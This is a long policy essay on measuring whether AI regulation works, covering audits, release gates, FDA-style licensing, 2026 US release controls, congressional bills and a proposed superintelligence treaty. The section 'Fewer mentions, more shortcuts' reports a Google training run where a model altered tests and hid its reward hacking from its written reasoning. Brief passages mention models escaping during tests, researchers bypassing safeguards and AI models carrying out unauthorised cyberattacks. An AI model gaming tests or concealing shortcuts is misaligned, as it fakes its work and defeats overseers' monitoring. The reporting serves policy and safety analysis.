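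Outside audits could check what companies do as well as what they write, but most are still shallow. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that most outside assessments rely on public information, and that developers who do share confidential information can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the two highest are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from more auditing, though they are also well placed to know its limits. An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them.

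Vishwarupe and colleagues add that outsiders often can't repeat the tests behind a claim that a model is safe enough to release. Some secrecy is sensible, since publishing a detailed test for biological weapons could help someone make one. They suggest letting approved reviewers see such tests in confidence, and limiting what a company may claim if it refuses this review.

Researchers would need to track what happens after a test to find out whether testing reduces harm. They could count how many releases a company delayed or changed because of a test. For Argon, they could count the security flaws that Google's partners fixed during the limited release and estimate how many of them attackers would otherwise have exploited. They would still have to consider whether Google would have limited the release without the test.

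### Fewer mentions, more shortcuts

A company that acts on a measurement may improve the measurement without improving the behaviour. Google gave an example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026), as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. During training, a model earns a reward for completing tasks, and it sometimes finds a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task properly. For instance, a model told to repair a program might alter the test that is meant to show whether the program works. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can look there for signs of shortcuts.

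In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts less openly, using related words 61 percent less often. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent, according to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

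If the signs in the solutions are a good guide, the model took about 126 shortcuts at the end of the run for every 100 at the start, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty led the model to leave shortcuts unmentioned. Google didn't use the first run in any model it released, so the figures don't show how often its products take shortcuts.

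The solutions suggest that the penalty did not meet the any-reduction standard, though someone who read only the model's reasoning would have concluded that it did. Google could tell because it had a second measure that did not depend on what the model wrote, much as the UN could check Afghan farmers' answers against satellite images.

A release gate could go wrong in the same way. If a company may sell a model only after it passes a known test, the company has a strong incentive to train the model until it passes. Suppose such training cut the share of dangerous models the test catches from 60 to 20 percent. More models would pass and the industry would look safer, but on the earlier figures the gate would no longer be worth its cost. Testers could look for this problem by keeping some tests secret and checking whether models do equally well on them.

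## What would success mean for licensing AI models?

Under a licensing system, a company may not release a model until the government, or someone acting for it, approves. Licensing is therefore a ban with exceptions. Milder rules let the company decide whether to release the model. Registration requires it to tell the government that the model exists. Disclosure requires it to publish information, such as how it tests for dangerous abilities. Liability makes it pay for any harm the model causes. If officials do nothing, the company can release the model under the milder rules but not under licensing.

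Liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company worth $50 billion can't pay for $500 billion of damage. Disclosure works only if somebody reads the information and acts on it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once advocated licensing for powerful models, but finds that lawmakers have since been converging on published safety frameworks, which are a form of disclosure.

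A government can also license the company instead of each product. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, has proposed requiring AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and have it reapproved every ten years. High-risk systems would need separate approval, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

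### What did licensing do for medicines?

Economists have studied the licensing of medicines more closely than any similar system. Under a 1938 American law, manufacturers had to show that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1962 Congress required them to wait for the FDA's approval and to prove that the drug worked. It acted after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. But the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, so the disaster is poor evidence of what the new law added.

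The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 amendments did more harm than good. Companies introduced about 42 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He used the earlier pattern to predict how many would have appeared without the amendments, and attributed the whole fall to them.

Peltzman then looked for the amendments' benefit. If many drugs before 1962 had been useless, doctors should have found out and stopped prescribing them, so sales of new drugs should have dropped off faster before the amendments than after. He found little difference and inferred that the amendments had prevented little waste. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescription drugs.

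Both halves of this calculation drew criticism. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. The number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the amendments, then the amendments roughly halved it, which is still a large loss but much smaller than the whole decline.

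Peltzman probably also underestimated the waste. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins criticised his method in a 1975 comment. Doctors may also keep prescribing a useless drug for years if patients tend to recover anyway. The FDA had experts review whether the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 were effective, and by 1984 it had ruled against 1,051 of 3,443 products, or about 31 percent. Some of these products may have sold badly, so the share of money wasted could have been lower.

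### Blocked products and delayed products

Suppose companies would sell 30 useful drugs and 10 useless ones without licensing, but 15 useful drugs and 1 useless one with it. Licensing would then block 90 percent of the useless drugs and half of the useful ones. Someone who counts only one kind of drug will report only one of these effects.

To compare the two, an analyst has to put a value on each kind of drug. If a useful drug brings 20 units of benefit and a useless one wastes 10, licensing prevents 90 units of waste but loses 300 units of benefit. If a useless drug also keeps patients from a treatment that works, causing 40 units of harm in total, licensing prevents 360 units of harm. That is more than the 300 units of benefit lost, so licensing passes the net-benefit standard.

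The result also depends on whether licensing stops the useful drugs or only delays them. If all 15 missing drugs eventually arrive, and patients lose a tenth of the drugs' value to the delay, the loss is 30 units instead of 300. Licensing then passes even if each useless drug wastes only 10 units.

Licensing officials have reason to give too much weight to the harm from products they approve, compared with the harm from delay. When a licensed drug hurts people, the victims and the official who approved it are easy to identify, but patients who die waiting for a drug may never have heard of it. AI companies, unlike these patients, can complain loudly about a delay.

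#### Different thresholds for different diseases

The right balance also depends on how badly people need the product. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated how strict drug trials should be for 25 deadly diseases. The conventional threshold allows a 2.5 percent chance that a drug with no effect will pass its trial by luck. For a trial of the same size, a stricter threshold lets fewer useless drugs through but rejects more that work.

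They used estimates of how much harm each disease does to calculate the threshold that would minimise the expected harm from both errors. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent. By this calculation, the conventional threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

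These results assume that half of the drugs in trials work. If only one in ten did, and the trial passed 95 percent of those, about 70 percent of the drugs approved at a 25 percent threshold would be useless. Patients and doctors might then stop trusting approval, and companies would have less reason to develop drugs that work.

An AI regulator could also vary its threshold, for example by setting a stricter one for open-weight models, because it could not reverse a mistaken approval once the weights were public.

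### How AI models differ from medicines

A drug company can give a drug to one group of patients and a placebo to another, then count who recovers. Researchers can run similar trials on parts of the AI problem, such as whether novices plan an attack better with a model's help. But they can't release a dangerous model in randomly chosen countries to see whether a disaster follows. So an AI regulator would have much weaker evidence about the harms that matter most than the FDA has about drugs.

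An AI model also differs from a drug in a warehouse because it can do harm before anyone sells it. It could escape during a test, a thief could copy its weights, or the company's own staff could use it carelessly. A licence that applies only to sales comes too late to prevent such harm.

Finally, most of a drug's benefits and risks fall on the patient who takes it, so a dying patient's willingness to accept risk can justify a lax threshold. But the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model and gains nothing in return for the risk. Peltzman's method would also mislead here because it infers a product's value from what buyers do. If a criminal kept paying for a model because it helped him hack, the method would count his payments as a sign of benefit.

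The comparison works better for the harm caused by delay. Security engineers use the same abilities as hackers to find flaws in their own software, so withholding a model can leave that software vulnerable for longer.

### The American release system in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

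Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had only 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nineteen days, but only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.

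OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, and said it had limited the release at the government's request. The government cleared a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, because companies face the threat of being treated as Anthropic was. The Center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of Trump, but its argument is persuasive, because a company has little choice if it expects the government to shut down its product for refusing a request.

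The government finished the framework in August and kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't even know which models it covers.

#### Did the interventions succeed?

The June order's stated aim was to promote both innovation and security. It set deadlines for agencies but no measure of results, so officials could meet every deadline without making any computer safer. One suitable measure would be how many more serious software flaws engineers fix during the early-access period than they would have fixed anyway. The clearinghouse that the order created to find flaws and coordinate repairs could collect the data.

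The government seems to have ordered the Anthropic shutdown because Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it for forbidden cybersecurity tasks. If the aim was to end foreign access to the two models, the order succeeded completely for nineteen days, though Americans lost access as well. It may have achieved almost nothing if the aim was to prevent cyberattacks. Anthropic said that other available models could already do the same things, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed. The company had an obvious interest in that claim, but the government disclosed no specific threat that would let anyone test it.

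Officials may have cared more about Anthropic's future behaviour. A White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of begging the company to cooperate. Before the models returned, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. By that measure the shutdown worked, as did Italy's block on ChatGPT, which led OpenAI to make changes. A full assessment would also include the work users lost and other companies' fear of sudden shutdowns.

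The GPT-5.6 delay is easier to defend because it lasted twelve days and trusted partners could use the model in the meantime. But nobody can judge whether it was worthwhile without knowing what the partners or the government did in that time.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but wants published thresholds, fixed timelines, clear outcomes and accountability. She notes that the government has long published in its export rules the encryption strength that triggers a review, while keeping its own methods secret. These reforms would make the system fairer and easier to study, but they would not be enough to show that the system reduced harm, because a fair and predictable review could still stop the wrong models.

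### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, would not set binding federal safety standards. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

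| Proposal | What its sponsors seem to want | How someone could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | Less harm, without stifling innovation or losing ground to China | Harm prevented, minus the value of products delayed or blocked |
| SAFE AI | Models that meet safety standards, human oversight and, if necessary, slower progress | Serious incidents, and the speed of progress compared with a forecast |
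| FRONTIER | Openness and outside checks, with little burden on small companies | Dangerous practices that companies correct after a check, and small companies' costs |

Schiff has come closest to stating the net-benefit standard. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes him in October as wanting "to minimize the harms" of an industry that could also do much good. But in his announcement of the bill, carried by Targeted News Service, he promised "much-needed oversight". Oversight is a means of reducing harm, but a regulator could supervise every frontier model without preventing any harm.

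The SAFE AI Act deals best with harm that occurs before a model is sold, because evaluators would test models before a company used them internally. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources used to develop them. Success would then partly mean reducing an activity, as in use reduction for drugs, and researchers could measure it by comparing progress with earlier trends. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem, though the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately.

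FRONTIER's aims have changed since its sponsors introduced an earlier version in July. One sponsor praised that version, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, for replacing differing state rules with uniform standards. The revised bill would not override stronger state laws, so it could improve safety and still disappoint anyone who wanted a single national rule.

All three bills would produce evaluations of models, which could measure how dangerous a model is but not how much harm the law prevented. A licensing regulator would also know how many models it refused and how long it delayed the rest. To estimate the harm prevented, someone would have to track when other models gained the abilities of each refused model and how people used them. Suppose the regulator blocks a model because it is good at attacking hospitals' computers, and an equally capable model appears elsewhere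 eight months later. Researchers could count the attacks people carry out with the second model in its first eight months. That would give a rough estimate of how many attacks the refusal postponed, though hospitals might have improved their defences by then.

### Readiness and results

Because no AI licensing law has a long record, analysts may judge these laws by their design. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score the rules of seven countries and the European Union. The score assesses "documented design and implementation readiness", including which risks the rules cover and whether the responsible institutions can carry them out. The paper states that the score does not estimate outcomes.

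Such a score is useful because a country that hires 200 qualified examiners is much more likely to make good decisions than one that passes the same licensing law and hires 5. But a government that treated its score as proof that the law works would be declaring success before seeing any results. The 200 examiners might approve every model, or take so long that developers moved abroad. Likewise, Peltzman and his critics could have agreed that the 1962 drug amendments were clear, binding and properly staffed, and still disagreed about whether patients gained.

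### Do open-weight models make licensing pointless?

American licensing rules can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems only three to eight months behind the best closed American ones.

Critics can argue that licensing only moves the danger. If the government blocks an American model, criminals will soon download a foreign one with the same abilities, while the block harms lawful American users and companies. The switch could even increase harm, because a company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and block accounts, but nobody can do this for a copy on a criminal's computer.

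Whether blocking a model increases harm depends on how many people switch to another one. Suppose that 1,000 people would try to use an American model for cyberattacks, and that its safeguards would stop 70 percent of them, leaving 300 successful attackers. If the government blocks the model, some of the 1,000 give up and the rest switch to an open-weight model, which has no effective safeguards but is less capable, so 40 percent of them succeed. Licensing then reduces the harm if fewer than 750 people switch and increases it if more do. For example, there are 240 successful attackers if 600 people switch, and 320 if 800 do.

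A defender of licensing can reply that a delay of three to eight months is valuable if engineers use it to fix the flaws that the new model would expose. Holding back an American model may also slow foreign rivals, since some Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones. A dangerous ability is also harder to get when fewer sources offer it. A large open-weight model needs expensive hardware, so many people would have to rent access from a hosting company, which a government can regulate. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

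I find neither side right about every model.

Delay is most useful when defenders have a specific repair to make, and least useful when the danger has no known remedy. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, continuing to block the American one prevents little harm and still deprives lawful users of it. A licence refusal should therefore lapse at that point, or at least come up for review.

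Licensing can do more about American open-weight models, because the regulator can act before anyone publishes them. The Anthropic shutdown took effect within hours only because the company ran the models itself. For an open-weight model, only a decision made before release would be effective.

### Should cheaper measures come first?

Opponents of licensing can also argue that a government should restrict models only if less burdensome measures fail. Bentham's objection to needless punishment and the necessity step of the proportionality test rest on the same idea.

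A licensing law can pass the net-benefit standard and still be the wrong choice. Suppose licensing alone would prevent 90 units of harm at a cost of 40, for a net benefit of 50, while faster software repairs and outside audits would prevent 70 at a cost of 10, for a net benefit of 60. If adding licensing to the repairs and audits would prevent only 20 more units of harm at an additional cost of 40, the government should adopt those measures without licensing.

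The United States is already trying a measure less burdensome than licensing. In September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with Trump that relies largely on steps such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. Schiff doubts that voluntary promises can last, because a company that takes more care than its competitors risks falling behind.

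The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in an OpenAI plan for federal rules depend on methods that do not yet exist. A licensing regulator would need many of the same methods. Their absence is a reason to fund better testing under either audits or licensing, but it is a stronger objection to licensing, where a bad test can keep a useful product off the market.

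Waiting for less burdensome measures to fail is sensible when the failure would be small and reversible. It is a poor rule for a model that could cause a catastrophe, or for weights that nobody can take back once released, because the first clear failure might be the catastrophe. For those models, the government would have to act on forecasts and near misses.

Both sides should also judge failure by the same standard. AI models have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. A supporter of licensing who concludes from this that voluntary measures have failed is applying the eradication standard, which licensing would probably fail too. A fair comparison would consider how many attacks to expect under each policy and what each policy would cost.

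## Would a ban on superintelligence have to be perfect?

A ban on superintelligence would have to be nearly perfect if almost any project that built a superintelligence would kill everyone. If the danger is smaller, or if people can use extra time to reduce it, an imperfect ban could still do a lot of good.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Almost 65,000 people soon signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The statement didn't specify who would decide when to lift the ban.

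Politicians in the United States and Britain have since proposed their own bans (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could spend up to 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass when it appeared in September 2026 (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026), but Sanders plans to revive it in January (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*).

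The bill would cover more than most people mean by superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". A court might decide that some models already on sale fit that description.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that would eventually include almost every country.

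| Subject | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Large training runs | Banned above 10²⁴ floating point operations |
| Medium training runs | Above 10²², American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| Existing models | People may keep using them, but further training may not exceed 10²³ operations |
| Chips | Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared, monitored site within 120 days |
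| Research | No work on more efficient general-purpose training or better AI chips, but medical and other specialised work may continue |
| Verification | On-site monitoring, interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers, and up to 20 short-notice inspections per country per year |
| Enforcement | Sanctions first, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would have major drawbacks. It would deprive people of useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to foreign inspectors. Governments could also abuse their new powers. The halt might last for decades, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist. Robert Trager of Oxford University, writing in Foreign Affairs in December 2026, saw little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI for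 now and proposed an international standards body instead.

### A ban that is "80% avoided"

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a 2025 online post about banning AI as capable as people, compares such a ban with tax law. Large companies obey the letter of tax law and still avoid perhaps 80 percent of what it was meant to achieve. The post argues that society can live with that in taxation, but not with an AI ban that is "80% avoided". Scher and colleagues likewise write that a country's dash to superintelligence must not happen "even once".

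The formula for repeated attempts shows when this is right. Suppose ten projects would build superintelligence if it were legal, and each had the same independent chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe per project | No ban (10 projects) | Ban 80% avoided (8 projects) | Ban 80% effective (2 projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| 10% | 65% | 57% | 19% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 75% |
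| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If each project were certain to end in disaster, a ban would have to stop all of them to succeed, unless delay has some value. If each of ten projects had a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster, a ban that stopped eight of them would cut the total risk from 65 to 19 percent, which could save billions of lives. Even if eight of the ten evaded the ban, it would cut the risk by 8 percentage points. Someone who says that an imperfect ban is useless must therefore believe that each project would be almost certain to end in disaster.

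The exception is a danger that all the projects share. Scher and colleagues cite many experts who put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. If that means a 10 percent chance that every superintelligence would be fatal and a 90 percent chance that none would be, stopping only some of the projects doesn't lower the risk. Someone can then think extinction is unlikely and still want a nearly perfect ban. A shared danger is plausible if all the developers use similar methods, but less plausible if some are much more careful than others.

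### How much cheating could a treaty survive?

A ban could prevent superintelligence entirely even if people often broke its rules. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models using more computing than the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, and none of those models was a superintelligence. A laboratory that secretly trained another model like them would break the treaty without causing the disaster it is meant to prevent.

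This margin for error is deliberate. As the lawyer's post points out, a law that defined the forbidden AI as whatever leads to extinction would be useless, because nobody could prove a violation until it was too late. The lawyer wants limits like those in nuclear agreements, where inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, and prefers to define them by what an AI can do, since companies could find ways round a compute limit. Scher and colleagues would also rather limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

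How much cheating the margin allows depends on how many chips a cheat can hide. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the limit. A secret cluster of 1,000 would take only 12 days, and they aren't sure governments could find one that size. But a training run a hundred times the limit would take those 1,000 chips more than three years. Hidden clusters are a realistic worry because smugglers have already brought hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents into China.

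The margin also shrinks as researchers discover better training methods. *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper, on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold each year. If a dangerous model needed a hundred times as much compute as the treaty allows, a threefold annual fall would bring the requirement down to the legal limit in a little over four years, and a sixtyfold fall would do so in less than 14 months. Restrictions on research that halved the slower rate would extend the four years to more than eight.

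A partly obeyed treaty might therefore hold for years but not decades, unless governments could stop most of the research as well as the large training runs. A halt to research would be harder to verify, since a few people with ordinary computers might discover a better method.

*The Closing Window* separates failures that governments could reverse from those they almost certainly couldn't. A government that refuses inspections can later accept them, but researchers can't unlearn a more efficient training method. Creating a dangerous model would also be nearly impossible to undo. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it, and no known method can prove that its owner has deleted every copy. The new agency that Sanders and Casar want would face the same problem when supervising the destruction of any superintelligence.

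Officials may not notice when they have waited too long, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or which model will be the first dangerous one. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them now, even if governments never impose a halt.

### Is delay enough?

Many people who worry about superintelligence want to slow its development without banning it. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Berliner Zeitung's *Wettlauf zur Superintelligenz*. They asked the American government to work with other countries on tools that could slow AI development if necessary.

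Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in November that stopping AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he suggested a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and safety. Casar replied that governments must ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

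For someone who values delay, a ban succeeds if it gains time and people use that time to make superintelligence safer. An incomplete ban may not gain much time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

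Whether such a delay is long enough depends on how quickly safety research advances. Suppose researchers need eight more years at their present pace to learn how to control a superintelligence, and companies would build one in three years without a ban. A ten-year ban gives the researchers enough time. But if the ban halves the pace of their research, they need sixteen years and the ban ends six years too early. The delay might still be worthwhile, because partial progress could reduce the danger.

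People also disagree about when a delay would help most. Some AI companies hope to use AI systems to do much of the safety research. If that works, a one-year pause after such systems exist could achieve more than a five-year pause before then. Scher and colleagues consider this plan an irresponsible gamble, because the early systems might be untrustworthy or unable to solve the safety problem. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that could last much longer in case the problem turns out to be very hard.

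### Could a ban backfire?

#### Oppressive enforcement

Critics fear that a lasting ban would require a worldwide police state. It would require considerable new powers, with inspectors watching data centres and governments tracking where some researchers worked. Enforcement could also start a war if one country bombed another's data centre. Under the draft treaty, members would promise not to retaliate for such a strike, but this would not bind countries that never joined.

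Defenders of a ban reply that ordinary regulation has stalled technologies before while the rest of society carried on. No American nuclear reactor that began construction after the 1970s entered service until 2023. Governments have also kept human cloning and the genetic modification of babies extremely rare without watching everyone's homes. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a halt, adds that few people own dozens of advanced AI chips. Most people could keep using today's chatbots and would barely notice a ban on developing better ones.

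These examples are good evidence that governments can slow a technology without tyranny, but weaker evidence that they can stop every project. Other countries went on building reactors. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. The history therefore supports a ban meant to cause delay more than it supports a ban that must never fail.

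How oppressive enforcement would be also depends on how long the ban has to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and governments could keep track of that many people fairly easily. But tens of millions of people may know the basics of AI. If training methods improved until a home computer could produce a dangerous model, a government would have to monitor all those people or let the ban fail. Scher and colleagues agree that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable, which is one of their reasons for restricting research early.

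They also argue that superintelligence is a greater threat to freedom, since perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in history. That argument should worry anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it won't persuade people who think it is far away, because they would have to accept new surveillance to prevent a distant danger.

#### Less careful developers

A ban might stop only the developers who obey the law. Suppose that without a ban, a careful company would build superintelligence first, with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. If it succeeded, nobody else could do harm. A careless rival that built it instead would have a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, so a ban that stops the company but not the rival raises the risk from 10 percent to 40 percent. The ban reduces the risk only if it has more than a 75 percent chance of stopping the rival too, since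 a 25 percent chance of failure multiplied by 40 percent is 10 percent.

This is a strong objection to a ban in one country. The draft treaty is meant to answer it by covering every country and denying chips to those that refuse to join. If the careful company's own chance of causing a catastrophe were 35 percent, a ban would need only a 12.5 percent chance of stopping the rival. So the objection also depends on how much safer the careful developers are.

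#### Stalled safety research

Engineers usually make a product safer by building it, watching it fail and correcting the fault. If a ban lets AI researchers study only older models, they could spend years on theories that turn out to be wrong. The draft treaty tries to limit this problem by letting researchers keep working on existing models and allowing exceptions for safety tests.

The treaty's supporters agree that the hardest problems may appear only in more capable models. But they think the first serious failure of such a model could kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct it. Allowing some further development is a reasonable way to learn if early failures are likely to be small, but slower research on weaker models is safer if the first failure could be fatal.

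#### A sudden jump when the ban ends

Computing power could also build up during a ban. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, it would grow sixteenfold in ten. Companies could use all of it as soon as the ban ended, and AI might then improve too fast for safety researchers to keep up.

A ban that limits only training would have this problem. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on better chips and let the coalition cap how many chips factories make. Governments could reduce the danger further by raising the training limit a little each year. These measures would work only if the ban ended in an orderly way. If the treaty suddenly collapsed, every country would have a reason to use its spare chips immediately.

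### What is it worth to reduce the risk?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates how much people should be willing to pay for protection against AI. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which American officials value saving a life. Removing a 1 percent chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over twenty years, that comes to $5,000 a year, or about 5 percent of GDP.

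Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address a roughly 0.3 percent risk of death. In his fuller mathematical model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

The best amount to spend on reducing the risk from AI depends heavily on how dangerous AI is and how well the spending works. *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter, reports several of Jones's results. In one case, where spending could halve the risk, the best amount was about four times what the American government spends on defence. It fell to 8.3 percent of GDP if the risk was half as large, and to 5.9 percent if spending could cut the risk by only a fifth. It rose to 29.5 percent if the lives of children and grandchildren counted too.

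These figures don't measure the value of a ban, because Jones asks how much to spend on making AI safer, and people could spend that money while development continued. As Gilson (2026) explains, he also considers both the risk that a superintelligence wipes out humanity and the risk that somebody uses AI to create a virus that kills everyone. A ban on superintelligence might not prevent the second, since a less capable model could be enough to create the virus.

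### What would people give up?

A ban would also deprive people of any benefits of the forbidden AI. Suppose more advanced AI would add one percentage point to annual economic growth, and a ban prevented this for twenty years. Without the ban, incomes would be 22 percent higher by the end of that period and about 11 percent higher on average over it. By Jones's rough calculation, removing a 1 percent risk is worth 5 percent of GDP a year, so the ban would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe by a little over 2 percentage points to be worth its cost. A ban that removed a quarter of a 10 percent risk would therefore pass the net-benefit standard, but even a perfect ban would fail it if the risk were only 1 percent.

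Some economists expect AI to raise growth by far more than that. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) asked how large a one-time risk of human extinction people should accept in return for such growth. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. They should accept a 33 percent risk if doubling someone's income always adds the same amount to their well-being, but only 2 percent or less if extra income matters less than that to people who are already rich.

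If AI could halve death rates through better medicine, even the more cautious people in Jones's calculation should accept a 25 percent risk, because dying of cancer is as bad for them as being killed by AI. This reasoning leaves out future generations, who would lose far more if humanity died out than if cancer remained uncured.

Jones's thresholds compare developing AI with never developing it, whereas the draft treaty would postpone it. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could immediately halve that number, a ten-year delay would lead to 300 million more deaths, equal to nearly 4 percent of everyone alive. The delay would be expected to save more lives than it lost only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 4 percentage points. But many of the 300 million would be old, while extinction would also kill the young, so counting years of life lost instead of deaths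 would favour the ban more.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that it would be worth giving up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to remove the risk from AI, even at the low estimates it associates with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who doubts the danger. But this figure is for making very powerful AI safe, and the model assumes that such AI makes the economy grow by 30 percent a year. A ban would give up that growth, at least for a time, so the figure supports safety research more than it supports a ban.

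### What if the danger is small?

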